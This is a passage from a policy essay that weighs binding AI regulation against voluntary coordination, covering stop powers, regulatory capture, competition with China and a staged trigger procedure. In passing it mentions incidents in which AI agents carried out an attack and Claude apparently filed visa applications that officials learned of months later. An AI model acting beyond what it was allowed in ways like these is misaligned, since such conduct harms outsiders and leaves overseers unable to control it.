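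A legal power to stop an AI system may also fail because the system has no working off-switch. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, kept 1,213, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped it, they mostly lacked legal authority in cases of economic and informational harm, and the technical means in cases involving agents or physical harm. The percentages are rough because the classification depends on what people reported and on the models' judgement. Still, a law that lets officials order a stop should also require developers to keep the ability to carry one out. Of the forty laws and policies that Perez surveyed, only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none fully covered when a system may restart.

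Officials will also stop safe models by mistake. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Officials who stop every flagged release will stop 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. The policy is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 6.4 times as much harm as a stop (116 stops divided by 18 dangerous models). If each stop lasts two weeks and costs $20 million a day, the threshold is about $1.8 billion of harm. This supports reserving the power for severe dangers and keeping each stop short, with a quick appeal. It is a weak argument against having the power at all, since a model that helps someone attack a power grid could easily do more harm than that.

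### The case for a regulator

The argument for a direct regulator usually has three premises, and they are not equally strong.

The claim that developers' incentives differ from the public's is well supported. The victims of the July attack were outside OpenAI, and a cautious developer can lose customers. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a July statement asking for an international ability to pace AI development. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a similar proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would all have less need to ask for this if their companies could slow down alone without losing ground. But the incentives also overlap a good deal, because an attack by a developer's own agents embarrasses it and invites new laws. Some failures come from ignorance, as Virkkunen's remark about agents suggests, and a fine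 helps with those only if it makes companies spend more on monitoring.

Developers can withdraw voluntary access, but so far the number of participating companies in the United States has grown. The June export-control episode may be one reason, in which case the access was never entirely voluntary. A subtler danger is that evaluators may soften their findings so that they are invited back. This does not always happen, as METR publicly contradicted Anthropic after Anthropic had given it access. A legal right of access would remove the temptation and add little burden for developers that already cooperate.

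Developers can change what they do without the threat of penalties, as the nuclear operators and the many agencies that accept easy recommendations show. It is much more plausible that penalties are necessary for measures that would take away a large part of a developer's lead over its rivals. Even then, the penalty has to be likely and large enough. A regulator with small fines and few inspectors may achieve less than a coordinator whose requests come from an official with the President's support.

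The three premises together make a good case for legally requiring developers to report and to admit evaluators, but a weaker one for licensing every model, because licensing would also require officials to judge in advance which models are safe.

### The case for coordination

Speed is the most common argument for a coordinating body. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over model developers began more than five years later, while Trump's task force was at work within days. But the AI Office sent formal requests about three weeks after it got its powers. Enforcement can be fast once a law is in force, but legislation is slow, so a government that waits for a crisis to start drafting will lack the powers when it needs them. The fastest official action of 2026 was the June directive, which the Commerce Department issued under existing powers three days after Anthropic's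 public release.

Those who favour coordination also argue that the companies have the expertise and will be more candid with officials who cannot fine them. The AI Office's small staff supports the point about expertise, but a regulator can also draw on outside experts. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent scientists that can formally alert it to a risk. Candour matters most for near misses, and governments can have one body receive near-miss reports in confidence and another enforce the rules. Accident investigators and transport regulators have long divided the work in roughly this way.

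Critics of regulation warn of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. Coordinating bodies can also be captured, perhaps more easily, because they depend on the firms' goodwill and, like the task force, may deal with them through an industry association. A regulator at least has to issue formal decisions, which courts can review and outsiders can compare.

The last argument against binding rules is that they would help China. Prabhakar and colleagues put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026. Reporting incidents takes days of staff time and would barely reduce that lead, but a long pre-release review could reduce it a lot. The argument is therefore roughly right about powers to stop a release with no deadline, and mostly wrong about duties to report incidents or admit evaluators.

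Competition takes a different form for Europe because the leading developers are foreign. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, thinks that enforcement against them is politically fragile and that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people use AI. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would test how far the Commission is willing to go. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups are urging European leaders to back full enforcement. If the AI Office never used its strongest powers for fear of trade retaliation, it would in practice be a coordinating body.

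### Mixed designs and the charge of capture

Most workable proposals combine the two approaches. Under Article 93, for example, a developer can offer commitments when the AI Office is considering action over a serious risk, and the Commission can then make them binding. The company keeps some choice over the remedy, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did with money market funds, but it cannot quietly drop its commitments. With such a power, the White House could have made the Accord's commitments binding.

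Amodei has proposed a mix of coordination and direct regulation for the United States. His September essay called for evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinated checkpoints as models grow more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

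The waiting period is the most novel part and the most vulnerable to the argument about China. If it halted all progress, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a quarter and all of a lead of three to eight months. It would probably use up much less, since the developer could still sell the model and do research with older ones. The more AI is already speeding up AI research, the more of the lead the wait would use up, but the more useful it would also be. If AI contributes little to that research, the wait is pointless.

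Embedded evaluators and blocking powers would address a weakness in the European law because they would apply during training and testing, before a model reaches the market. The AI Office is also interested in embedded evaluations and has invited experts to a workshop on them, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

David Sacks, who leads the task force's study of AI risks, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that large companies support rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. If complying costs $30 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company earning $30 billion and 30 percent at one earning $100 million, a difference an incumbent could well find attractive.

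Careful drafting can remove much of this problem. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a federal law could do the same. The waiting period would also burden the companies with the strongest models most, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to protect them. Sacks's charge is most convincing when applied to the power to block training, because the leading companies would find it easier to pass tests they had designed themselves. Congress could reduce this risk by having a public institute write the tests and by requiring officials to give reasons for each decision to block. The companies' support for a rule is a good reason to read it closely, but it does not show whether the rule would reduce the danger.

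### A decision procedure

A government should go through the following steps separately for each thing it wants developers to do, because it doesn't need the same design for all of them. For example, it can require incident reports without licensing models.

1. Estimate what the measure costs a developer, including sales lost to rivals that do not adopt it.
2. Estimate what the developer already stands to lose by refusing, from customers, insurers, lawsuits and existing laws. If this is more than the cost, a coordinator mainly has to supply information and a date.
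3. Check whether an outsider can confirm that the developer has complied. If the developer decides what the outsider sees, a promise is hard to tell from compliance.
4. Check whether anyone who receives the outsider's findings can act on them.
5. List the developers that have not joined. A voluntary scheme that omits one company with a dangerous model may protect nobody.
6. Ask whether the public could tolerate the first failure. Coordinators can learn from accidents that a country recovers from. If the first one could be catastrophic, the binding power has to exist beforehand.

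Coordination is enough when the second step comes out in its favour, the next three reveal no serious gap, and the first failure would be tolerable. It will often be enough for sharing test methods or agreeing on a report format, but probably not for delaying a profitable release.

Where the answers are uncertain, a government can start with coordination and decide in advance what would end it.

| Event | Binding power to add |
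|---|---|
| Officials learn of a serious incident from the press or the victim | A duty to report by a deadline, and a duty on the receiving office to investigate |
| A developer withdraws or narrows an evaluator's access | A legal right of access, with fines for refusal |
| A signatory misses a dated commitment by more than 60 days | Fines in proportion to turnover |
| A developer releases a model despite an evaluator's written warning of severe harm | A power to suspend the release, with a time limit and an appeal |
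| A company outside the voluntary scheme catches up with the leaders | Rules for every developer above a set size |

The 60 days are a judgement, and a government could choose another number if it did so before anyone missed a deadline. The first event has already happened in Brussels. In the United States, Hugging Face noticed the July attack first, and the State Department learned of Claude's visa applications months after the earliest one. A federal duty to report incidents, with someone responsible for following them up, is therefore easy to justify now. The evidence so far gives less support for a legal right of access, since no developer is known to have shut out the American institute, but such a right would place little burden on cooperative companies.

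The power to stop a model is different because the American government has already used it. Realistically, the government can either keep using export controls with no published criteria or pass a statute that defines when officials may stop a model and how a company can appeal. Developers should prefer the statute, and so should anyone who worries that officials will hesitate to use a legally doubtful power when they most need it.

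Someone also has to declare that a trigger has been met. The coordinating body is a poor choice, because it would be announcing its own failure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could make the finding, but that finding could not itself activate a penalty, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Congress could instead enact the binding powers now and leave them inactive. When GAO reported that a trigger had been met, the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to activate the matching power or explain to Congress why not.
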